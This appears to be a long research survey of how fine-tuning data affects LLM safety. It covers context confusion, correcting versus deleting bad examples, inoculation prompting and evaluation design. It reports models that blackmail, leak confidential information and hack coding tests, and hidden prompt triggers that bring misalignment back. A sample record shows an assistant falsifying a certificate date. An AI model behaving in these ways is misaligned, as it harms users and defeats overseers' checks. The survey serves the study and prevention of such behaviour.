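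*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) recounts research from 2023 and 2024 showing that fine-tuning on even harmless data weakened chat models' refusals, though less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples did. Newer models behave the same way. In *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), fine-tuning Llama 3 on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful responses on a jailbreak test from 10.5% to 22.9%.

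### Harmless training for agents

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, extended the finding to agents. They fine-tuned models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and then gave them both harmless and harmful tasks:

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
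| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

All three models completed many more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused less often. The other two refused slightly more often, so they probably completed more harmful tasks because they had become better at browsing. The evidence of reduced caution is clearer for Gemini 2.0 Flash in coding tasks, where its refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%.

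*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on scenarios from the agentic misalignment study. After training on about 1,000 harmless tool-use examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model leaked confidential information in 15.5% of runs, up from 4.6%. The rate was 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the examples for the same tasks, and 7.3% with a public tool-use dataset. Blackmail stayed below 1% in all three cases. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but a different prompt might give a different result.

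### Good advice in the wrong context

Harmless data can also teach a model a habit that is right in the training examples but wrong elsewhere. Suppose Harbour Lettings fine-tunes its assistant on sound record-keeping advice, such as keeping every gas certificate and engineer's note. An employee then asks what to do with the bank statements of applicants who never became tenants, and the assistant wrongly recommends keeping those too.

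Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, call this context confusion. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write 1,000 training examples for each of three subjects, along with 1,000 test questions about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong. An LLM judge checked the training examples, and the researchers removed the few that it considered misaligned, generally under 1%. They then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of misalignment rates over the four models:

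| Subject of the training data | Subject of the test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Factual accounts of risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

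The increases for physical safety were smaller in the Llama models, about 6 percentage points, partly because these models already gave many unsafe answers.

These rates aren't estimates of how the models would handle typical privacy questions, because each test question mirrors a training question. One training question is about whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals before storing recordings or preserve them for later analysis. The matching test question is about whether a smart-home service should get consent before preserving background signals in recordings. The researchers also had another model make the test questions harder. When they reworded the privacy questions, misalignment fell somewhat but stayed well above its original level, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect.

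They also looked for context confusion in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They picked 391 examples in which the model chooses between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. The matching test questions included which groups of job applicants to avoid if you don't want to hire an unreliable employee. Training on these examples led to more misaligned answers than training on 391 random Dolly examples. Data can therefore cause context confusion even if nobody wrote it for that purpose, although the researchers still had to select the examples and write test questions to match.

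### Why general benchmarks missed the damage

Bakman and colleagues gave the trained models three broader tests. On one of them, the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The other two tests used only harmless prompts, so this experiment doesn't show whether the models also became worse at refusing harmful requests. A general benchmark contains few questions about any one subject, so a large change in one subject barely changes the average. In most cases, training on one subject had little effect on the other two subjects. The largest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose misalignment rate on privacy questions rose to 13% after training on the accounts of risky acts.

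*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar blind spot. Fine-tuning two GPT models on empathetic conversations or customer support caused a relative drop of 17% to 24% in their accuracy on a test of when to share personal information. Their general knowledge didn't suffer, and their scores on AgentHarm changed by at most 2%. AgentHarm measures whether models refuse openly malicious tasks, so it doesn't detect failures of discretion such as mentioning a client's illness in an email.

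Broad tests can also detect damage without showing which dataset is worse. In Dixit's experiment, general safety scores fell by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, although the models leaked at very different rates.

### What changed inside the models

Bakman and colleagues wanted to see how advice about research data could affect answers about private data, so they compared the models' internal activations before and after training. For each subject, they computed a direction for misaligned responses, much as Rodríguez and colleagues had done for harmful requests. These directions were nearly perpendicular, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found directions with a similarity above 0.8 across different harmful datasets. The models had therefore learned separate misaligned behaviors rather than becoming generally malicious.

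The researchers next measured how training changed the model's representation of the training questions at each layer $l$:

$$s^l = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{train}}}\left[\hat h^l(x) - h^l(x)\right]$$

Here $h^l(x)$ is the original model's activation at the last token of question $x$, and $\hat h^l(x)$ is the trained model's. Adding this average shift to the original model's activations on the test questions produced significantly more misaligned answers than adding a random shift. So changing how the model represents a question can trigger the habit without changing its weights.

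The test questions probably undergo this shift because the original model represents them much like the training questions. In a simplified layer that multiplies its input $h$ by weights $W$, an update $\Delta W$ changes the output by $h\,\Delta W$, so the outputs for similar inputs shift in similar directions. Consistent with this, training and test questions had similar activations at the start and shifted in similar directions, and both similarities were much weaker for unrelated questions. When the researchers reduced the overlap during training by subtracting part of the test questions' average activation, misalignment fell in most settings. The models also learned the training answers slightly less well (a final error of 1.32 instead of 0.94), so weaker learning may explain some of the improvement.

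### General and targeted safety examples

When fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often, the usual remedy is to mix safety examples into the new data. Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset, to the 1,000 examples about research data. Misalignment on the privacy questions didn't fall steadily as the number of safety examples grew, and it stayed high even when they made up 80% of the mix. A different set of 2,483 safety examples didn't reliably help either.

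Examples from the affected subject worked far better. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions, less than 5% of the mix, returned misalignment to its original level. For equal treatment, 25 examples were enough, and for physical safety, 10 were enough for the Llama models and 50 for the Qwen models. These numbers are probably too low, because the examples came from the same set of generated questions as the test. A curator who knows only that privacy might suffer couldn't match the examples to the test as closely and would probably need more of them.

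Fang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why more data may not help. If a share $r$ of the training mix is safety data, its weight relative to the rest is $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. Under some simplifying assumptions, the loss of safety is bounded by

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O(\text{mismatch in prompts}) + O(\text{mismatch in responses})$$

where the mismatches compare the added safety data with the data that originally made the model safe. A larger share shrinks only the first term. If the added prompts are about the wrong situations, the mismatch remains however many of them there are. The formula gives an upper limit without its constants, so it can't tell a curator what share to use.

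Goel and colleagues' results are less encouraging about mixing. They wrote two responses to each of 3,000 office requests. In one, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant, and in the other, it asked before opening them. Training GPT-4o-mini only on the first kind cut its accuracy on the privacy test by 98%. An equal mix of the two still cut accuracy by 65%, while training only on the responses that asked first reduced it by less than 1.5%. The mix may have worked less well than Bakman and colleagues' 50 examples because its two halves taught opposite habits for the same kind of request, and neither half came from the test's subject. A curator may therefore get more from changing how the assistant behaves in the ordinary data than from adding safety examples to counteract that data.

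### Evidence that safety training can last

Safety training doesn't always wear off. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and ran the same RL on each:

- **Baseline:** SFT on generic data, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- **Documents:** training on documents about the constitution, then the same generic SFT.
- **Documents and harmlessness:** the documents, then high-quality SFT on harmless behaviour.
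- **Documents and values:** the documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead on the honeypots, the constitution tests and the automated alignment assessment throughout RL. The cleanest comparison is between the baseline and the documents version, because only the documents differ. However, all the RL environments targeted harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lead would last through a long run of RL on coding.

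Plaut tested later training with a different aim. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks in which most requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. For example, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks, while an unsafe one guesses. Plaut trained four open-weight models with direct preference optimization, first on pairs of responses that differed in safety and then on pairs that differed in helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is

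$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where $S$ is the average safety score, from 0 to 3. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.2, safety training alone 2.4, and both in sequence 2.2, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The measured average was 84%, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. A figure above 100% means that helpfulness training slightly improved safety, though this may be noise. In the reverse order, almost none of the helpfulness gains survived safety training.

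The helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. Both stages also used the same tasks, and helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety scores across the training data, so the second stage put little direct pressure on the model to become less safe. In the context confusion study, by contrast, every training example reinforced the habit that was wrong in the test.

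The training method may matter too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as a buffer during RL, since a model that rarely writes harmful responses gives RL few of them to reinforce. SFT doesn't have this limit because it can train a model on responses the model would rarely write itself.

Safety may also last longer if the model learns it earlier. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, trained base models on a mix of safety and general reasoning before any post-training. They then ran RL on Qwen3-4B, once with safety tasks and once with general tasks only. Leaving out the safety tasks lowered the final safety score by 13.2 percentage points for a model without the early training, but by only 1.4 points for a model with it. The effects of early training don't always last, though. In OpenAI's experiment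 with documents about misaligned AIs, the harmful effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning. This was good for safety in that case, but it shows that later training can remove what a model learns from documents.

### How much safety data, and which kind

Fang and colleagues compared sources of safety data at a fixed share of 10%. They fine-tuned each model on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and medical questions, and averaged its rate of harmful responses on four chat tests:

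| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails (public dataset) | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis (public dataset) | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| The model's own responses, with unsafe ones revised | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

Adding BeaverTails made Llama and Qwen much less safe than adding nothing. *DataRx* (2026) also reports that safety fell as the share of BeaverTails rose, and suggests that noisy examples are the cause. Poor data quality might also partly explain why PKU-SafeRLHF failed against context confusion, since it shares several authors with BeaverTails. As in the experiments on self-generated refusals, the model's own responses worked well here. For these, Fang and colleagues aimed for an even split between prompts that the model already handled safely and prompts where its first response had been unsafe.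 The safety data reduced most models' accuracy on the ordinary tasks only slightly, but Mistral's score on a pronoun test fell from 82% to 73%.

Adding more safety data doesn't reliably help, even when the source is good. In the *DataRx* experiments, a few examples from Aegis greatly reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts in their early training and got the best balance at 25%. With only unsafe prompts, harmful responses fell to zero, but the model refused many harmless requests and became less capable. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Portuguese model, increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. False refusals nearly doubled, though the test used only 34 prompts.

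These experiments used different models, datasets and training stages, so they do not support a single percentage for all cases. Harada and colleagues also found that two datasets can complement each other in one model and conflict in another, although they measured skills, not safety. For small models, a share of about 10% is a reasonable starting point for preserving chat refusals, to be compared with a few lower and higher shares.

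To choose targeted examples, a curator can look for situations where the habits taught by the ordinary datasets would be wrong. For example, the curator might add questions about personal data if a dataset teaches the model to recommend keeping records, or questions about job applicants if it teaches the model to pick the best option. Nobody will think of every case, and Bakman and colleagues regard finding the vulnerable subjects in advance as the main practical difficulty. If a problem turns up only after training, good examples in the prompt may be enough to contain it. In most of the researchers' tests, 2 to 32 such examples removed nearly all the context confusion, whereas a general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed effects.

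## Deleting, correcting or relabelling bad examples

Adding good examples can offset bad ones, but a curator can also edit the bad ones directly. Suppose an audit finds that Harbour Lettings' fine-tuning data contains records in which the assistant agrees to redate a gas certificate. The curator could delete such a record, correct its response, or relabel it by changing the prompt so that it openly asks for the bad behaviour:

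| Option | System prompt | User message | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | You are the office assistant of Harbour Lettings. | Can you redo the certificate with the 1st on it? | Done. The certificate now shows the 1st. |
| Delete it | None | None | None |
| Correct it | The same | The same | I can't put the 1st on it, because nobody checked the boiler until the 9th. |
| Relabel it | You are the office assistant of Harbour Lettings. You falsify dates whenever staff ask. | The same | Done. The certificate now shows the 1st. |

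### Deletion against correction

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad examples with correcting the same ones. The training data for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat, with 6,849 examples of each. Epifano used one random ordering to choose which bad examples to edit, then either deleted them or had a Gemini model replace the advice with a medically accurate answer of similar length, format and tone. Training on each version of the data ran for the same number of steps, with three random seeds. An LLM judge scored the models' answers to 56 open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment. Training on the unedited data gave a misalignment rate of 28.5%.

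| Share of bad rows edited | Rate after deletion | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the bad rows had no clear effect, while correcting them cut the rate by about a third. The difference between the two methods was 7.3 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval (1.5 to 13.2) because there were only three seeds. The difference was larger and more certain when half of the bad rows were deleted or corrected, but at 10% it could be due to chance.

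Deletion may have done so little because a third of the mixture was still bad advice even after Epifano deleted half of the bad rows. The fixed number of steps also meant that the model saw the remaining bad rows more often. To check how much this mattered, Epifano deleted the same quarter and added an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate was 23.1%, halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Some of the benefit of correction therefore comes from having any correct medical examples. The rest may come from correcting the answers to the original prompts, but a second set of three runs left this uncertain.

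The model also gave better medical answers after correction than after deletion. When a quarter of the rows had been edited, a judge scored the corrected model's answers 12.9 points higher out of 100 on 200 medical questions kept out of training. Multiple-choice medical exams showed neither this difference nor the damage from the bad examples, since every model tested this way scored within a point of the original.

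Correction also beat deletion for Gemma-4-12B, by 5.1 percentage points, and for bad financial advice, by 14.9 points. But all of these models used a very small LoRA addition to a single layer, so the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

Training on correct answers can also repair a model that has already learned the bad advice. Epifano trained the 28.5% models for another 107 steps. The rate fell to 2.4% with corrected answers to the original prompts, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions and 14.9% with ordinary chat. A curator who discovers the problem late therefore may not need to find the bad rows if they know what subject those rows cover. The repaired models still gave worse medical answers than the original model, and Epifano didn't test whether the repair lasts through further training.

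### Wording or content

A correction changes both what a response recommends and how it is phrased. To separate the two, Epifano had the rewriter paraphrase 10% of the bad rows while keeping every claim, including the false ones. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for the untouched data, so rewording alone showed no clear benefit. The correct answers that came with the original dataset did about as well as the rewriter's (25.1% against 24.8%). Both results suggest that a correction's content matters more than its style, although three seeds are too few to detect small differences.

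Epifano's paraphrases kept the advice format, but a larger change of form can still matter. Li and colleagues found this when they converted datasets between conversation and code, for example by turning a stated taste for out-of-tune recorder solos into a Python function that returns the same sentence.

Epifano also tested whether corrections reduce misalignment more when they sound especially careful. The model trained on answers to unrelated questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets in place of the deleted quarter. Telling the rewriter to answer as a careful, honest, harm-avoiding assistant lowered the misalignment rate by 0.85 points compared with a neutral instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

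This needn't contradict Anthropic's finding that rewriting advice to fit the constitution greatly reduced misalignment on honeypots. A question about a bicycle chain rarely involves an ethical conflict, so a careful assistant has little to do differently. The neutral rewriter was also a released chat model, which probably writes fairly careful answers by default. Anthropic's rewriter worked on dilemmas and was given the relevant part of the constitution. Anthropic also wanted to change what an agent does under pressure, whereas Epifano was trying to prevent damage from bad advice. A closer test of Anthropic's result would apply both of Epifano's instructions to the dilemmas.

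One of Epifano's comparisons suggests that correctness isn't the only thing that matters. The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The human answers that the askers had accepted gave a rate of 26.3%, almost the same as deletion, while the neutral model-written answers gave 21.8%. Both sets were presumably mostly correct, so the assistant-like style of the model-written answers may have helped, though one of the three judges didn't find a clear difference.

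### Finding the bad rows

Before editing anything, a curator has to find the bad examples. An LLM judge can read each one and score its content. Training data attribution instead estimates how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. A common version uses influence functions:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $\ell(z)$ is the training error on example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. The formula estimates how much $\phi$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training. Computing $H$ exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers either approximate it, for example with EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare the gradients of $\phi$ and $\ell(z)$ directly.

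Attribution can distinguish bad examples that contribute more to misalignment from those that contribute less. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced a misalignment rate of around 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The least influential examples were also harmful, but without them the more influential ones made up a larger share of the data.

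They also found that 5% of the examples were enough to produce roughly the full misalignment rate, which helps explain why partial deletion does so little. The rankings were specific to the model, so a curator can't safely reuse one computed on a cheaper model. For two of the three datasets, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from separate runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

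Epifano's own attempt at attribution failed. The best method predicted the effect of deleting groups of rows well on the ten groups used to develop it (correlation 0.87), but not on 20 new random groups (−0.05). Scoring the rows by attribution took nearly 12 hours on an expensive processor, while an LLM judge cost a few dollars and did better. Correcting the 685 rows that the judge rated most harmful gave a misalignment rate of 22.3%, compared with 25.1% when the attribution method's top 685 were corrected instead. Of those 685, 159 were harmless.

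A judge works especially well when the bad data is distinctive. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed half of the mixture, choosing what to remove in several ways:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
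|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC attribution | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Deletion can therefore work very well if it catches nearly all of the bad data. Epifano never deleted more than half, so those experiments are most relevant to a curator who can find only some of it.

Rosser and Lee studied a harder problem, in which nobody had planted the cause. They trained a partly trained OLMo 3 model further on about 25,000 ordinary examples and looked at seven behaviours that appeared, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods rated most responsible. For six of the seven, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with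 a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 10% rated most responsible didn't make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often.

The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned many of these habits as part of how an assistant talks, and that almost any chat training brings them out. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this explanation. Refusal was the exception, since it did not increase after coding-only training and deleting examples did reduce it. Deletion may therefore help with a model that refuses too much, but a careless filter could also remove refusals that the model needs. The study used a small LoRA version of OLMo's training, so the full process might give different results.

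### Swapping one teacher's responses for another's

Replacing the responses in fine-tuning data can remove a behaviour that persists when the bad examples are deleted. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model would blackmail people in a version of the agentic misalignment test and often doubted that the year was 2026. Neither trait persisted with OLMo's original responses, which came from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

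The researchers then changed only the responses to selected prompts. For blackmail, they chose 540 prompts where at least one of the two responses involved roleplay, and for date confusion, 734 where at least one mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's removed the corresponding trait. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce the trait.

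This fits Epifano's results. After a deletion, the model handles similar situations by generalizing from the same teacher's remaining examples. A replacement shows it a different response. But blackmail didn't have a single source. Almost every selection of prompts the researchers tried affected it, including 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when users keep saying the model is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher. The researchers call the results preliminary.

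Swapping labels doesn't always work better than deleting records. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a similar comparison on OLMo 2's preference data, where each record has an accepted and a rejected response. The researchers either deleted the records most associated with a harmful behaviour or swapped their labels. According to Epifano, swapping reduced the behaviour more than deletion at the largest of three sizes, but not at the two smaller ones.

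### Asking for the bad behaviour

Sometimes the curator can't replace the bad responses. A large set of coding solutions might teach useful skills but also contain reward hacks, which pass the tests without solving the problem. Inoculation prompting, a form of relabelling, keeps these responses and adds an instruction $c$ to the training prompt that openly requests the bad behaviour. The user's ordinary prompt $x$ has no such instruction:

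$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x), \qquad \text{while the deployed model writes } y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

This is the reverse of Anthropic's temporary instruction, which is removed before training.

SFT pushes harder on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Suppose the assistant would normally begin its reply to the certificate request with "Done" 1% of the time, but 60% of the time when the system prompt says that the assistant falsifies dates. Including that instruction in training reduces the upward push on "Done" from 0.99 to 0.40. The model then learns less from the example, and what it learns applies mainly when the instruction is present.

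Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. A prompt that described the code as subtly faulty also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the fault failed. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

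*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them pretrained on extra documents about aligned AIs. A strongly worded inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in these models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing the instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four of five cases, this correlated with how well the instruction worked (0.57 to 0.90). Small changes in wording can still matter. In one experiment, the model had to learn mathematics from examples in which the user was always right, without learning to agree with every user. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The paper also reports that the method sometimes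 made models more willing to follow harmful prompts, and that the curator has to know in advance which behaviour to name.

### When the behaviour returns

An inoculated model can look safe in an ordinary test but still misbehave when given its training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five datasets of bad advice. The average misalignment rate was 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt, which calls the model a malicious, evil assistant.

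That prompt asks for bad behaviour, so some misalignment is unsurprising. It is more worrying that harmless prompts can also trigger misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt to inoculate GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code. The trained model then gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. Another experiment used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate a model against adopting Hitler's persona. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back, though results varied widely between training runs.

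Shared words are only part of the explanation. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely a model's internal activations on each test prompt matched those on the inoculated training examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. A developer could use activation similarity to decide which system prompts to test first, but the correlation doesn't show that the activations cause the behaviour.

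The source of the training responses also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested the model with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the trivia answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. With the model's own answers, harmless prompts and prompts opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment. Training other models on their own answers didn't reliably help.

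Diluting bad data can leave the same kind of hidden problem. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test. The rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. When the model was instead trained on 10,000 good chat examples after the insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was about 0.4%. Epifano didn't test for such triggers, so deletion, correction and later repair might all leave some that the 56 questions don't reveal.

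Several groups have tried to close these gaps. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, restored the inoculation prompt and trained the model to respond as it does without the prompt, which reduced the remaining misalignment. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, kept the inoculation prompt on the examples with the bad behaviour and added clean examples with many other prompts. Some of these prompts ask for the opposite behaviour, which should make the model less likely to treat any unusual prompt as a trigger. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught the base model an invented word for a setting where unsafe behaviour is allowed. This reduced misalignment but did not outperform an ordinary inoculation prompt, and similar prompts without the word still increased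 misalignment.

A fixed training prompt can also make inoculation prompting look more effective than it is. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that a model may show less of a behaviour only because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. A control with an irrelevant prompt helps separate this effect from that of inoculation. O'Brien and colleagues instead used 64 paraphrases of the inoculation prompt, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed sentence.

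The evidence for inoculation is also weaker in RL, even though developers already use it there. Anthropic has reported using it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked their tests in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the system prompt. A model trained without any protection did so in 50% of cases when tested with its training prompt.

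Suppressing a bad response also doesn't teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes models trained on examples in which the assistant agrees with the user. After inoculation, the models rarely corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer. If the curator knows the right answer, training on it is more direct. Inoculation makes more sense when the bad examples teach a skill the model needs and replacing them all would be impractical.

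## Testing whether a change in the data worked

Many published experiments don't show whether a given edit to the data, such as rewriting refusals, adding tool definitions or correcting bad examples, had any effect. Some changed several things at once, as Anthropic did when it added tools and new system prompts to the same environments. Others report a difference that a second training run might not reproduce.

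### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether adding tool definitions to the refusals reduces harmful tool calls, the curator of Harbour Lettings' data would need to train the same starting model separately on two datasets that differ only in those definitions. If one dataset has more examples or one run has more training steps, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the definitions.

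Epifano's comparison of deletion and correction is worth copying. Both methods edited the same rows, and every model trained for the same number of steps. Each seed set the initial weights of the LoRA adapter and the order of the data, so Epifano could compare versions within a seed. The rewriter had to keep each answer within 25% of its original length. Epifano chose the main comparisons and the judge before the runs, which removes the temptation to report whichever result looks best.

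Epifano also decided in advance to call two methods equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference between them lay inside a set margin. Telling the rewriter to act as a careful assistant changed the misalignment rate by −0.85 percentage points. The interval, from −1.9 to 0.2, was well inside the margin of 4.5 points, so the two instructions count as equivalent. Deleting a quarter of the bad rows changed the rate by −1.7 points, but the interval ran from −5.4 to 2.0 and the margin was 1.85, so the result is unresolved. Deletion may have had a modest effect that was undetectable with three seeds.

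The control's data can't always match the changed data in every respect. If the rewritten responses are twice as long as the originals, for example, the same number of examples contains twice as many tokens. The curator can then train two controls, one with the same number of examples as the changed data and one with the same number of tokens.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how much length can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In their first experiment, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice did little harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Their test had only eight questions, with 50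 answers to each, so the exact rates are uncertain. Anthropic's rewritten responses probably contain longer deliberation than the originals, so the same check would be worth running on them.

The curator then needs several scores, because an edit can improve one and damage another:

| Test for Harbour Lettings | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with tools | Backdate an electrical safety report | Harmful calls and written refusals, separately |
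| Harmless request that looks harmful | Correct a certificate on which the engineer typed 2062 for 2026 | False refusals |
| Ordinary request that needs a tool | Find the date of the next gas check | Correct calls |
| Honeypot | Emails reveal a plan to replace the assistant, along with a manager's secret | Harmful actions |

None of these requests should appear in the training data. The first row needs two counts because models sometimes make the forbidden tool call and then refuse in writing. The third row is there to detect a model that looks safe because it has stopped using its tools.

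### How many runs a comparison needs

Two conventions determine the size of a test. A 5% significance level means that, if the edit did nothing, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that it will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. For true misalignment rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed per model is roughly

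$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Filtering honeypot transcripts by outcome lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 22% to 15%. For these rates the bracket is 0.2991 and the squared difference 0.0049, so telling them apart takes about 480 runs per model. Telling 3% from 1%, the rates from Anthropic's smaller and larger honeypot datasets, takes about 765. The large effects are much easier to confirm, since 22% and 3% differ so much that about 45 runs are enough.

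Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in each scenario, which was enough to show that a behaviour recurs. A curator comparing two wordings of a refusal would need more runs, because a test with 20 runs per model is likely to detect a change only if it is very large, such as a fall from 50% to 12%.

Even a test with no failures doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a true rate near 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

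### Why repeated runs are not independent

These calculations assume that each run is an independent sample of the situations the curator cares about. Running one scenario 480 times gives a precise rate for that scenario, including the effect of any quirk in its wording, but very little information about other scenarios. Dixit's 1,000 runs of a single leaking prompt have this limitation.

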